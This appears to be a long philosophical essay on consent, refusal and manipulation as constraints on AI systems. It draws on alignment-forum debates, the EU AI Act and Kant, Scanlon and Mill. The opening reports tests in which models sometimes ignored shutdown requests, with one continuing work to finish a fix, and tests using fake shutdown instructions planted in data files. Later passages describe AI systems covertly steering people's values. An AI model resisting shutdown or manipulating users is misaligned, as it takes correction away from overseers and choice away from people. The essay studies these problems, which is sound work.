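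The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions with real developers. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. No model complied every time in every setting, so none met the condition that an agent obey with probability 1. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature. Some models tried to finish their work first. Kimi K3 was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and told to stop, but it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

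When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, non-compliance on command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and reached 47.5% for Qwen. The researchers also hid shutdown requests in data files that the models read, which the models should have ignored. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden ones, while Fable 5 stopped for one. A system that obeys any text resembling a shutdown request lets anyone who can write to its files stop it, so in practice the system must also recognise whether a request comes from the person with the right to refuse.

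These tests measure how a model responds to a request, not whether anyone would have noticed that a request was necessary. No published study seems to have estimated vigilance, in Carey and Everitt's sense, among people who supervise language models. Nayebi suggests ways to measure his agent's five values in current systems, but not the refuser's vigilance. An experimenter could estimate vigilance by giving supervisors tasks where she knows their information favours stopping, and counting how often they stop. The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, whose evaluators approved more wrong answers after training made a model more convincing, though people with more time might do better.

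## Telling manipulation from advice

An AI system could keep its operator vigilant by inventing stories about malfunctions, and Carey and Everitt's conditions would permit this. A rule against manipulation would forbid it. Anyone who adds such a rule to a refusal-dependent constraint rejects premise 3. But the rule can't bar every act that changes the conditions of refusal, since good advice changes them too.

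A patient with a kidney tumour refuses to have an operation until after her daughter's wedding in the spring. Her doctor tells her that by then the tumour will probably be inoperable. She doesn't want to hear this, but she asks some questions, thinks about it overnight and agrees to have the operation next week. The doctor has changed her answer, and nearly everyone would call what he did advice.

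Suppose a colleague had seen her instead. He gives her the same facts, but he knows that her mother died in the hospice across the road, so he arranges to meet her in a room that overlooks it, at the end of a long day, and asks her to sign before she goes home. She signs. He has not lied, threatened her or hidden anything about the operation, and she would have agreed after a calm discussion anyway. Most people would still say he manipulated her. A workable definition of manipulation has to include what the colleague did without including what the doctor did.

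### A distinction built on free will

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that manipulation has a precise definition. He studies how to make safe "brain-like" AI, meaning general AI with motivations loosely modelled on people's. He would like such a system to be dependably averse to manipulating anyone, so he asks what people mean by "manipulation".

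His answer starts from people's habit of treating their own feelings as properties of things, as they often do when they call birthdays exciting. When someone's movements surprise them, they likewise assume that something inside that person is unpredictable. If the movements still lead to a predictable result, such as a sip of coffee, they say the person wants that result. They picture this wanting as a starting point with no causes of its own. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, they trace the press to Bob's will rather than hers, and say he manipulated her.

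Byrnes thinks this picture is false, because desires have causes like everything else. People partly notice this. Someone who learns that a hormone from his empty stomach is making him want food may feel slightly like a puppet. The better an observer can predict a person, the less the observer needs the idea of an uncaused will. For an AI system with a very good model of the patient, the doctor's news and the view of the hospice would be two inputs that each lead, by predictable steps, to a signature. Byrnes compares this with balancing a pile of rocks, where nobody thinks about letting the rocks decide for themselves.

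He adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. Those who are good at influencing others take advantage of this, which is why a famous manual is titled *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI system with a strong goal and an aversion to manipulation might do the same, shifting a society's norms towards its goal over many years while classing everything it did as helpful counsel.

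Several people who commented on the post denied that the distinction needs an uncaused will. One described deception without mentioning free will, as A telling H falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give H wrong beliefs, which H then acts on in a way that suits A. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that engineers can say what a system is controlling for without any mystery about where its aims came from. Byrnes agrees that a well-defined concept may lie close to a confused everyday one. He means his account of free will to show only that nobody should assume this, and his main argument is that the proposed definitions all fail. He offers no opinion about language models, which he does not work on.

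The two consultations differ even if both are predictable. If the scan had shown that the tumour could safely wait, the doctor would have said so and the patient would have gone on refusing. In the room overlooking the hospice, she might have signed even after a reassuring scan. A perfect model of her would include this difference, so we could use a good enough predictor to tell the two doctors apart, provided somebody could say which differences matter.

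### Four definitions

The table applies four candidate definitions to the doctor and his colleague.

| Manipulation is | The doctor | His colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Changing her values from what they would have been if he had done nothing | Manipulates, if the news changes what she cares about | Does not manipulate, if he changes only her plans |
| Pushing her away from what she would conclude on reflection | Advises | Also advises, because she would have agreed on reflection |
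| Trying to bring about a particular decision | Manipulates, if he is trying to persuade her | Manipulates |
| Reducing her power to direct and correct changes in her values | Advises | Manipulates, if the definition covers decisions as well as values |

Harms proposed the comparison with doing nothing in 2024 as a stopgap, because he did not know how to separate good influence on people's values from bad. His formula scores an AI system's policy as

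corrigibility = empowerment × similarity.

Empowerment is how much more power the person has to get what she values under the policy than she would have if the system did nothing. Similarity measures, from 0 to 1, how close the values she is likely to have under the policy are to those she would have if the system did nothing.

Suppose a system that only books the patient's appointments scores 4 for empowerment and 1 for similarity, a total of 4. If it also tells her about the tumour, empowerment rises to 10. But the news makes her care less about her career and more about her children, and similarity falls to 0.3. The total is now 3, so the system keeps quiet. Harms himself called the measure a bad choice, because it discourages an AI system from even discussing the history of philosophy with someone. (He has since discarded the formula for another reason. Its measure of power could reward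 an agent for wrecking the world.)

Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant only what people want for its own sake. In his view, an AI system may tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell them harrowing stories about pigs that change how much they care about pigs. This reply covers a patient who merely moves her operation forward, but not one whose priorities change because she has learned that she might die. Such news often has that effect, and most people wouldn't want doctors to prevent it.

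The comparison also makes it hard to protect anyone from a third party. If a quack would have won the patient over if the system had stayed silent, rescuing her from him counts as changing her values. Harms suggested comparing the system's behaviour with a momentary silence instead of a permanent one. The system could then defend her when she asked, but the measure would miss a remark that took a week to change her mind.

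Comparing her with a better-informed version of herself avoids some of these problems. Byrnes considers a definition on which an AI system manipulates a person if it pushes her away from what she would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, and counsels her if it pushes her towards that conclusion. This definition permits large changes of mind, including the one that follows a diagnosis. Byrnes sees no way to train such an abstract aim into the kind of system he studies, and he is unsure whether unlimited reflection would have a definite result.

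The greater difficulty for a rule about refusal is that this definition depends only on what the patient decides. The colleague counts as an adviser because he moves her towards the decision she would have reached on reflection. An honest doctor can count as a manipulator if telling her the truth pushes her away from her considered view. This would happen if she would have put the wedding first after months of thought, but the news frightened her into agreeing to the operation.

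A commenter's simpler proposal has the same weakness. He calls persuasion counsel if it is good for the person persuaded, and manipulation if it is bad for her and good for the persuader. Both doctors want to save the patient's life, so both give counsel by this definition, but so would a doctor who lied to her for her own good.

### Caring what she decides

An adviser who has no preference about what someone decides has no reason to steer her. This is the best argument for defining manipulation as trying to bring about a particular decision, and the definition also fits the everyday idea well. Designers might build an adviser with no such preference by using methods like those that make an agent indifferent to shutdown.

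Byrnes rejects this definition because he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover unexpected truths and explain them to people, and an adviser who doesn't care whether anyone understands will explain things badly. If the patient takes "inoperable" to mean that she will not need an operation, a good doctor notices and tries again in other words. The doctor is then working out how to change her beliefs, which will also change her wishes.

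One commenter suggested that the adviser should aim for the patient to understand the evidence fully, but not for any particular decision. This separates the two doctors well, because asking her to explain the news in her own words improves her understanding and a view of the hospice does not. But someone still has to choose which evidence she is given. An adviser who favours the operation could pick ten facts that support it, make sure she understands each one, and leave out any that count against it.

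Most patients also don't mind a doctor who hopes they will agree, as long as he says so. Another commenter would therefore let AI systems try to change people's minds if they do it openly, without much pressure, and with arguments a person can follow. His example is a system that helps a company write the rules for the company's own models. If the system thinks a rule is a mistake, it should leave a note explaining why, not frame the discussion so that the company drops the rule. By this standard, the doctor may say, "I think you should have the operation", and give his reasons.

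Another way to detect steering is to look at results. Suppose an AI system is good at persuasion and wants a world full of pink ponies. We can predict that people will want pink ponies after talking to it, even if we know nothing about them. Predicting where honest advice will lead requires knowing who is receiving it. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients who fully understood the news about their tumours would choose the operation, and 20 would go to the wedding first. The doctor's patients should divide in roughly that way. If all 100 of his colleague's patients signed, their own priorities could not have decided the matter.

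An outsider could run this test without knowing what anyone was thinking, but would need many similar cases and a good estimate of the 80. The test is of little use for decisions on which nearly everybody agrees. Almost all patients with appendicitis accept surgery after honest advice, and the commenter who proposed the test acknowledges that good advice sometimes leads very different people to the same answer.

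### Steering one's own change

The remaining definition concerns what the person can do while her values are changing. Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* that human values are malleable, since they change over people's lives and are often unsettled to begin with. The post belongs to a series, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, which concludes that AI systems should "neither cause value change illegitimately, nor forestall legitimate cases" of it. An assistant that holds Bob to the preferences he had when they met would break the second half of this rule even if it never persuaded him of anything.

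Ammann measures the legitimacy of a preference change by self-determination, roughly how far the person can direct the change and correct its course. She imagines two people, Daniel and Elsa, who both come to love jazz, but only Daniel's change seems fine. Since they end up with the same preference, the difference must lie in the process, as in Pettigrew's account of how preferences form.

This definition distinguishes the two doctors better than the others do. The patient who hears the news in the morning can ask questions, get a second opinion, and change her mind again overnight, while the patient who has to sign before she goes home has little chance to do any of this. Under this definition, the doctor can also do more than avoid bad methods, because giving the patient more time increases her control.

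The definition is less clear about changes that nobody can reverse. The patient cannot unlearn the news, and if it makes her care less about her career, she may be unable to care about it as she used to. She did not direct that change, but the doctor did nothing wrong. Ammann could answer that the patient was still free to decide what to make of the news, but then the definition, like Pettigrew's account, gives little protection against a party that can predict what she will decide.

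The power to correct a change also protects only people who want to use it, and Bob no longer wants to once he is a contented conspiracy theorist. And the definition does not settle who should be in control when someone has signed an agreement to bind her later self and the later self objects.

### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that a precise concept of manipulation must exist even if nobody has found it. In his reply to Byrnes, he supposes that a general intelligence breaks a problem into smaller ones and hands each to another copy of the same problem-solving process. One copy could often do better at its own task by taking over another copy's effort, but a mind whose parts did this all the time would get nothing complicated done. So any capable mind of this kind must already have some method to stop its parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth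 guesses that different minds would arrive at much the same one. He admits that the argument gives no hint of what that method is.

Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet sweater. The dryer's hottest setting would dry it in time but would also shrink it. The person doesn't give up on looking nice just to get the sweater dry. Byrnes thinks this is because brains don't really hand tasks to separate parts. The larger plan stays at the back of the person's mind, as the rest of a painting does when someone looks at one corner of it. For AI, this suggests only the familiar idea that a system should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and drop any plan that would bother her.

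Wentworth answered that people do lose track of the larger plan and pursue a subgoal long after it has stopped being useful. Another commenter replied that even so, a person who needs to buy food may tie a string round his finger as a reminder, but does not think of making himself vomit so that he will be hungrier and buy more. Neither side explained why the first way of influencing oneself seems reasonable while the second doesn't come to mind.

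Even if Wentworth is right about minds, the concept might not carry over to a doctor and a patient. The parts of one mind serve a shared goal, so we can tell when one part has interfered with another. The doctor and the patient may not share a goal, because the doctor wants her to live as long as possible and she may not want that. What she wants is also not fixed in advance. Byrnes makes this point about an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a system would protect its goal from change, but doing so would teach it nothing about people who are still finding out what they want.

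### Asking the adviser what he is doing

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, argues that nobody could separate manipulation from advice by listing forbidden techniques. He describes a valet whose ageing billionaire employer is dividing his money among his grandnephews and asks for the family photograph albums. The billionaire won't get through them all, so the valet can influence the will by putting a good or bad picture of one grandnephew on top. The valet should instead bring a representative selection or ask which qualities the billionaire wants to reward.

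In a harder version, the billionaire wants to give the money to charity, has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could stress administrative costs, animals or the billionaire's own community. Each choice would give the billionaire different values, and all of them would fit the vague ideas he started with. Armstrong adds that a list of forbidden techniques is pointless if an AI system can convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour. He concludes that we have to judge the outcome by comparing it with some idealised version of what it should have been.

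Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, replied that people could ask the system about its aims instead. If an AI system were trying to make him value something without his knowledge, he would object, however pleasant the conversation, so he would ask it what it was trying to achieve. If it answered honestly, he would tell it to stop, and it would. If it lied, further questions would probably expose inconsistencies, unless it kept up an elaborate set of lies. He thinks there are no unclear cases between a system that accepts correction and one that is working hard to deceive him.

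The great advantage of this reply is that nobody has to define manipulation in advance, because the person being influenced decides what she will accept. If the patient asked the colleague why he had chosen that room and he told her, she could demand another room and another day.

But she has to think of the question. Armstrong replied to Christiano that it is trivial to mislead people with true answers. An AI system steering what a man put in his will could say that it was helping him write it to the best of his abilities, as its programming required. The colleague could also truthfully say that he wanted her to appreciate how urgent the operation was.

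Wei Dai, another commenter, raised a case in which nobody misleads anyone. An AI system openly says that the user should perhaps value something he does not value now, offers to go through the arguments on both sides, and answers every question honestly. But its grasp of moral philosophy is skewed towards certain kinds of argument, and it presents them so clearly that they are very convincing. The user ends up with a mistaken value, and no question he asked would have revealed the problem.

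Christiano accepted this. He wanted a system that helps people think in the way they want to be helped, and he did not expect it to remove the possibility of moral error. He also thought the system should answer to the user's present self, not the user's original self. Dai pointed out that the standard then moves whenever the system changes the user's mind, so small errors about how the user wants to be influenced could add up. Christiano's test therefore works best against hidden aims and much less well against an open, honest adviser who is wrong, though a right to refuse is supposed to protect people from both.

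### Settling for an approximate concept

People recognise many cases of manipulation without a definition, and a machine could perhaps learn to do so from examples. One commenter on Byrnes's post thinks this would be good enough. He accepts that no sharp line exists, because people's long-term wishes are unsettled. But he says a user could tell an obedient AI system not to influence her in any way she would consider manipulative, and to describe any borderline case so that she could decide. Harms suggests that developers begin cautiously, by collecting uncontroversial examples from a narrow range of familiar tasks and training the system to stay passive everywhere else. They would relax this restriction gradually as they learned more.

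Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agents, proposed replacing "manipulation" with a concept based on each person's own standards. He calls a process of changing one's mind legitimate if the person would trust its result in advance. People usually expect their later opinions to be better than their present ones, but they don't expect to remember next month what they had for lunch today, and they don't trust the opinions they will hold when drunk. Many refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more. The patient would probably trust the opinion she will have after a frank talk and a night's sleep, but she would not trust one she formed at the end of a long day while looking at the place where her mother died.

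This gives the right answer about both doctors, using the patient's own point of view. Demski concedes that it names the problem more than it solves it, since he expects an account of what makes a process legitimate to be as complicated as human values. He suggests training a fast AI system to predict where people's slower and more trustworthy thinking would lead. Byrnes agrees that "legitimate" is a more useful word than "not manipulative", but does not think it provides the precise definition he was looking for.

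Whether an approximate concept is enough depends on how hard the system looks for ways around it. A model that only wants to answer questions has little reason to look for gaps, but one that wants pink ponies will search for methods that work on the user and that she would not call manipulation. Another commenter expects that she would find the results of such a search manipulative if she could see them from outside. The optimist answers that a system that sincerely wants to follow her instructions would use its full intelligence to avoid manipulating her, instead of treating her standard as an obstacle. The two disagree more about whether developers can produce that motive than about the concept.

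Byrnes worries about a slower process, in which an AI system learns what counts as manipulation from people's judgements while also influencing those judgements. The standard can then drift along with the people it is meant to protect. He is unsure how serious this would be, because the system might notice that it was shifting the culture and disapprove.

### Where working rules draw the line

Lawmakers and AI companies have written rules against manipulation, although there is no agreed definition of it. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques are meant to materially distort someone's behaviour, or do so in effect, "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The techniques must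 also lead the person to a decision she would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

If an AI system, rather than a doctor, tells the patient about her tumour, it gives her information she needs. This improves her ability to decide, so the ban does not apply. A system that copied the colleague, by raising her mother's death late at night and pressing her to agree at once, might well impair that ability. But because she would have agreed anyway and the operation will probably save her life, two of the conditions are missing and the system has not broken the article. The law targets harmful manipulation, whereas a right to refuse is supposed to protect even a patient whose refusal would have harmed her.

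The European Commission's guidelines on the article distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion largely by openness. Under the guidelines, persuasion is transparent, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people able to judge for themselves, though it may appeal to their emotions. Manipulation mostly works through covert techniques and often exploits psychological weaknesses. According to the guidelines, a system may also learn such techniques in training without anyone intending it, for instance by exploiting human feedback. A definition based on the designer's aims would miss these cases. The Act's preamble exempts lawful medical practices that meet medical standards, such as explicit consent, but this is little help when the question is whether someone obtained that consent by manipulation.

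Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, influence can be manipulative without causing harm. Askell and Carlsmith write that the model should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses "or otherwise bypass someone's rational agency". It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Telling a patient a frightening truth about her tumour meets that standard, but deliberately reminding her of the hospice when she is tired does not. They add that if the model would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The colleague would hardly want to explain his choice of room. But a system that was sure it was saving the patient's life might be comfortable explaining its methods, so the check is weakest for a powerful party that believes it is doing right.

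OpenAI's Model Spec emphasised whose purpose the influence serves. Its 2025 versions told models never to steer users to pursue their own agenda, and counted "selective emphasis" and the concealment of relevant facts as possible forms of steering. The doctor emphasises one fact above all others, but he does so because it bears on the patient's decision. His colleague could say that he too has no agenda except her survival. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five broad values, which include honesty and transparency as well as human agency, and it now relies more on the model's judgement where there are no specific instructions. A model convinced that the patient needs the operation would have to judge for itself whether it is respecting her agency or bypassing it.

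## Relying on what a person would refuse

The rules against manipulation in the AI Act and the AI companies' documents restrict how others may influence a person's answer, but that answer still decides what happens. Some philosophers go further and replace the answer with something nobody can influence. Followers of Kant ask whether the person had a real chance to say no. Thomas Scanlon asks which rules anyone could reasonably reject. Others ask what the person would want if she knew more and thought for longer. All of them deny premise 1, because they think an act may be wrong even if the person agreed to it.

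### A chance to say no

Kant held that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. In his example, a man borrows money by falsely promising to repay it, and Kant says that the lender "cannot possibly assent" to this. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, takes those words literally to mean that the lender is unable to assent, not that the lender would mind. If someone steals an object that its owner was about to give him, he has still used her, even if she does not mind.

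For Korsgaard, a person can assent only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it. Suppose a man asks for a loan and falsely promises to repay it. If the lender sees through the promise but hands over the money because she wants him to have it, she is giving him a present, perhaps while pretending to believe him, rather than accepting a false promise. A false promise works only on someone who doesn't know that it is false, so nobody can agree to one. Any act that depends in this way on the other person's ignorance or powerlessness treats her as a mere means.

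O'Neill, in *Between Consenting Adults* (1985), similarly concludes that treating someone as a person requires leaving them a real possibility of agreeing or refusing, which coercion and deception take away. A warm manner is not enough, since a seducer can be charming, and it is not necessary, since a sales assistant can be impersonal without wronging anyone. Actual consent is not enough either, because it is often unclear what someone has agreed to, and their agreement may not cover the morally important features of a proposal.

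This standard applies to the acts that shape an answer as well as to the act the answer permits. The doctor in the earlier example chose a room overlooking the hospice. His patient could agree to the operation, but if he had told her why he chose the room and offered her another, his plan would probably have failed. It depended on her ignorance, so he used her even if the operation was in her interest. He also cannot defend himself by saying she would have agreed anyway, because on Korsgaard's view that does not give her the choice he took away.

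The standard also avoids the question of whether a person's judgement before or after a change should count. Professor Beth did not know what her dean's psychologists were doing and could not have stopped them, and that remains true even if she is enthusiastic about her new values afterwards.

Possible consent can fail even if nobody lies to the person asked. Wright (2019), in a doctoral thesis on Kant and truthfulness, argues that consent has authority only if it is informed, which requires access to expert knowledge that people can rationally trust. If drug companies routinely faked their trials, a patient could not give informed consent even to an honest doctor, because the doctor would have read the same faked reports.

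The honest prosecutor and the superintendent, however, pass Korsgaard's test, since the judge and the voter know what is going on and can refuse. Korsgaard also has a stricter standard, under which it is wrong to control anyone's reactions except by appealing to their reason. Otherwise, she writes, a person's reason is "worked, like a machine". Her examples include withholding something, tidying up an anecdote and choosing an emphasis to get the desired reaction. By this standard, Kumar's babysitter does wrong if she sets out the paints because she knows the child will then ask for them, but nearly everyone who tells a story well also does wrong.

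Korsgaard accepts that these are ideals and that people need other principles for dealing with evil. Kant said it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is. Korsgaard thinks the lie is permissible, because the murderer is already trying to use the other person's honesty as a tool. Harmless deception is more awkward for her, as when a philanthropist pretends to conduct a survey to find suitable people to give money to. She considers even this underhanded.

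*Respectful Lying* (2016) argues, against both Korsgaard and O'Neill, that lying to an innocent and competent person can sometimes respect her autonomy. Suppose a woman tells her sister that she loves surprise parties and wants her to lie about them if necessary. The lie works only because she does not recognise it, yet it is what she asked for. Korsgaard could reply that the woman agreed to the general policy, which she understood and could have refused. That seems right, but much then depends on how people obtain general permissions. A doctor might spend an hour persuading a patient to tell him that he may steer her however he likes.

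### What nobody could reasonably reject

In an essay for Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it would break any system of rules that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced general agreement". His theory, known as contractualism, does not require anyone to have accepted or rejected the rules.

"Informed" excludes agreement based on false beliefs, even reasonable ones. "Unforced" excludes agreement given under coercion or from a weak bargaining position, for instance when the other side can hold out longer. The voter's agreement to the superintendent's budget is forced because the voter has a weak bargaining position.

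Scanlon asks what people could reject rather than what they could accept, because some people are unusually self-sacrificing. Enoch describes a woman who goes hungry for her husband and sons and sincerely accepts the custom of doing so. Someone in her position could still reasonably refuse that burden, and this counts against the custom even if she never complains.

A contractualist decides whether a rejection is reasonable by comparing the burdens that different rules place on individuals. Suppose a rule let surgeons not mention a rare side effect, to save each patient five minutes. One patient in a thousand would lose her voice after an operation that she would have refused if she had known the risk. If surgeons had to mention it, the other 999 would lose only five minutes each. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, Scanlon compares complaints one person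 at a time, so the 999 small complaints do not add up to a large one. The patient who loses her voice could therefore reasonably reject the rule.

A persuasive hospital could get every patient to say the rule was fine, but its burdens would be the same. Scanlon points out that people can refuse a good justification or accept a spurious one. If Beth's dean had his psychologists brainwash her into accepting their treatment of her, her acceptance would do nothing to justify it.

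Influence can still affect the test, however. Scanlon adds that what people can reasonably reject depends on the aims and conditions that are important in their lives, which depend partly on their society. A party that changes someone's aims can therefore change how heavily a rule burdens her. Before the brainwashing, Beth could object that working every summer would keep her from other things she cared about. Afterwards, that objection is weaker because she cares about little besides work. To protect her, a contractualist has to apply the test to the brainwashing itself and ask whether people could reasonably reject a rule that lets deans change their professors' values.

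There is a good case that professors could reject a rule that let deans rewrite their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person's objection to a rule need not concern her well-being. For example, she may reject a rule that distributes burdens by race because it disrespects her, even if a lottery would have given someone else the same burden. Letting deans rewrite professors' values would show a similar disrespect for the professors' judgement.

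Scanlon's lecture *The Significance of Choice* (1986) suggests a deeper reason. He describes morality as a system of "co-deliberation", in which people govern their conduct by standards they can justify to one another. To take part, a person must be able to reflect critically on her reasons and act on the result. Scanlon uses this to explain why we do not blame people for what they do under hypnosis, if hypnosis suspends that ability. His account also gives everyone a reason to reject a rule that lets others disable this ability, since any agreement about rules depends on it.

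But nobody could reasonably insist on a ban on all influence, which would stop doctors from giving bad news and teachers from teaching. Contractualists therefore need narrower rules. *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee 2010) reproduces one from Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*. Roughly, it forbids a person, without special justification, from getting someone to do something by leading her to expect a return he does not intend to provide, if he can foresee that she will suffer a significant loss. The rule forbids Yadira's lie that she was collecting for refugees if fifty dollars is a significant loss to Dashawn, but it does not forbid the choice of a room overlooking a hospice, because the doctor promised nothing.

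A different rule could forbid doctors to press exhausted patients for a decision, and the doctor's wish to save his patient's life would not excuse breaking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon holds that an agent's intentions do not directly affect whether an act is permissible. This view is useful for restraining a powerful agent that is sure it is doing good.

Scanlon admits that his theory describes reasonable rejection without explaining it, so it may give little help to people who disagree about what is reasonable. It is also better suited to choosing general rules than to settling particular cases. Surely people could reasonably reject a rule that let surgeons operate on competent adults without their agreement. Under contractualism, whether a surgeon may operate on a particular patient therefore depends on the patient's actual answer, however foolish,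 and on rules about how the surgeon may influence that answer.

### What she would want if she knew more

The patient who refused surgery out of a mistaken fear of anaesthetics would agree if he knew the true risk. One could treat this informed answer as his real one. Some philosophers go further and hold that a thing is valuable for a person if an idealised version of her, with more knowledge and more time to reflect, would value it. The definition of manipulation as pushing someone away from what she would conclude on reflection also relies on comparing the actual person with an idealised one.

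The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to this theory, objects that there are many ways to idealise a person, which may give different answers. Correcting a factual mistake is fairly easy, because the person's aims can stay the same. But people's aims also conflict and change as they learn. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. If an altruist's idealised self has read it, she is an egoist. If she has not, somebody has to justify leaving it out of her education. Even if she eventually reads everything, the order may affect what she ends up valuing.

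A person who knew everything relevant might also be unrecognisable. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines that send light back and forth in intricate patterns. This other self says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but cannot explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand. Carlsmith sees no clear way to tell whether this being has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

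Ruth's case shows the difficulty on a smaller scale, because she chooses differently when her brain stimulator is on than when it is off. Her choices might still differ even if she had more information in both states.

Someone therefore has to choose the method of idealisation. If the person's present preferences determine the choice, the powerful party can influence those preferences as easily as it could influence her answer. If her idealised preferences determine it, the argument is circular. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. Even a bad method can also produce preferences that endorse it. For example, a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

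Carlsmith considers the reply that different methods may converge, or at least agree on many points. Almost any of them would correct the patient's belief about anaesthetics. But in harder cases, an interested party could choose the method that suits it. A hospital that wanted the patient with the kidney tumour to have her operation could imagine her after she had met ten grateful survivors, or, if it wanted to postpone the expense, after she had spent an afternoon planning her daughter's wedding. Carlsmith concludes that people may consult their imagined selves but must decide for themselves how much authority to give them. That returns the decision to the actual person, whom others can influence.

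### Losing the power to surprise

Even if everyone agreed on a method, someone would have to work out what the person would say. If the powerful party does this, the person's answer can no longer surprise it. For example, a surgeon who relies on his own idea of what his patient would say, instead of asking her, will not hear a refusal he did not expect.

*The possibility of consent* (Owens 2011) argues that people have an interest in controlling their own rights and obligations and those of the people around them. A surgeon who correctly predicts which operation his patient would choose, and performs it without asking her, has still released himself from his duty to her. Kant, as Korsgaard reads him, would also object, because he holds that everyone is entitled to reason things out for herself, however badly. Kant wrote that each citizen must be free to express "his objections or even his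 veto".

Asking patients what they want can reveal mistakes that a hospital relying on prediction would miss, even if a good model is better at predicting what a frightened patient wants than she is at saying it. Suppose a hospital predicts correctly for 950 of its 1,000 patients and never asks them. It treats the other 50 against their wishes, and without refusals, it can't tell which 50 they are. If it asked everyone before treating them, some of the 50 would say no. The hospital's errors may also favour whatever it already wanted to do, because its own view of good treatment probably influenced its predictions. The argument for relying on prediction is strong when a patient is unconscious and nobody can ask her.

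The hospital could leave the judgement to an outsider. Scanlon allows a trustee to accept or reject principles for beings that cannot agree to anything. A trustee might not share the hospital's interests, but a competent patient would still lose her say, and the trustee would still need information from someone.

A more cautious rule keeps the actual answer and adds the hypothetical one as a further condition.

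| | She would agree if better informed | She would refuse if better informed |
|---|---|---|
| She agrees | The surgeon may operate | The surgeon may not operate |
| She refuses | The surgeon may not operate | The surgeon may not operate |

A prediction can then block the operation but never authorise it, so the patient can still refuse when the surgeon expected consent. For a shutdown button, the equivalent rule would require an AI system to stop if its operators would object once they knew what it knew, even if nobody had pressed the button. The rule would apply, for example, when a misleading report keeps them from objecting. The system might still misjudge what they would say, but it would also have to obey the button, so the operators would be at least as well protected as with the button alone.

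A drawback of relying on what a person would refuse is that somebody may tell a competent adult that her agreement does not count because a wiser version of her would have refused. She then loses the ability to agree to something others expected her to refuse.

### Limits that no consent can lift

Some rules forbid an act whatever the person says or would say, so applying them requires no prediction. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill defends an adult's freedom to make his own mistakes, but agrees that a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery should be void.

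Mill argues that others should normally leave a person's voluntary choices alone, both out of respect for his liberty and because his choosing something is evidence that he finds it desirable, or at least endurable. By selling himself into slavery, however, he gives up all future use of his liberty. "It is not freedom," Mill writes, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." He will also remain a slave whether or not he wants to, so his remaining one is no longer evidence that he finds slavery desirable or endurable.

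Mill's point about evidence also explains why such a limit protects people from influence. If a worker can leave at any time, an employer who talked him into taking the job has to keep him willing to stay. A slave owner would need to persuade him only once, at a time the owner could choose. If the contract is void, the owner cannot enforce it no matter how persuasive he is, so he largely loses the motive in premise 4. Kant's ethics may contain similar limits. *Never Merely as a Means* argues that his ban on using people includes some duties that do not depend on their consent.

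Mill thought his reasons applied well beyond slavery, although ordinary life continually requires people to accept smaller limits on their freedom. He discusses Wilhelm von Humboldt's proposal that contracts for personal services should expire after a limited time and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage just by declaring the wish to. Mill thought people should probably have some freedom to withdraw from any contract, except perhaps one about money. But he found Humboldt's argument too simple, because people also have obligations to those who have relied on their promises and to any children of the marriage.

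A right to withdraw is less paternalistic than a ban, since people can still agree to what they want and lose only the power to make their agreement permanent. But it does not help someone whose new preferences keep her from wanting to withdraw, or a patient whose operation is already over.

Absolute limits can also prevent choices that deserve respect. A rule that nobody may consent to losing their competence would have overruled the Dutch patient who chose to live with the brain stimulation that made him manic. Mill's reasoning does not require such a rule here, because the doctors could undo the change. His reasoning counts more heavily against irreversible changes.

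*Scanlon on substantive responsibility* argues for protecting people from some of their own choices. It holds that the value of a set of options depends on the outcomes a person can achieve by choosing, and on how well placed she is, given her dispositions, to achieve the good ones and avoid the bad. The option of signing an irrevocable contract might then benefit someone who can consider it in peace, but harm someone facing a persuader who knows her weaknesses in detail. The case for removing that option therefore becomes stronger as the persuader becomes more skilful, though removing it still takes something from people who would have used it well.

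Mill was more willing to restrict persuaders than the people they persuade. He opposed limiting the number of pubs merely to reduce temptation, because that treated working people like children. But he thought sellers' interest in encouraging drunkenness justified restricting them. He also saw considerable force in the argument that people should make their choices, wise or foolish, as free as possible from manipulation by those who profit from those choices. He could not decide whether this argument justified punishing the keeper of a gambling house while the gamblers went free.

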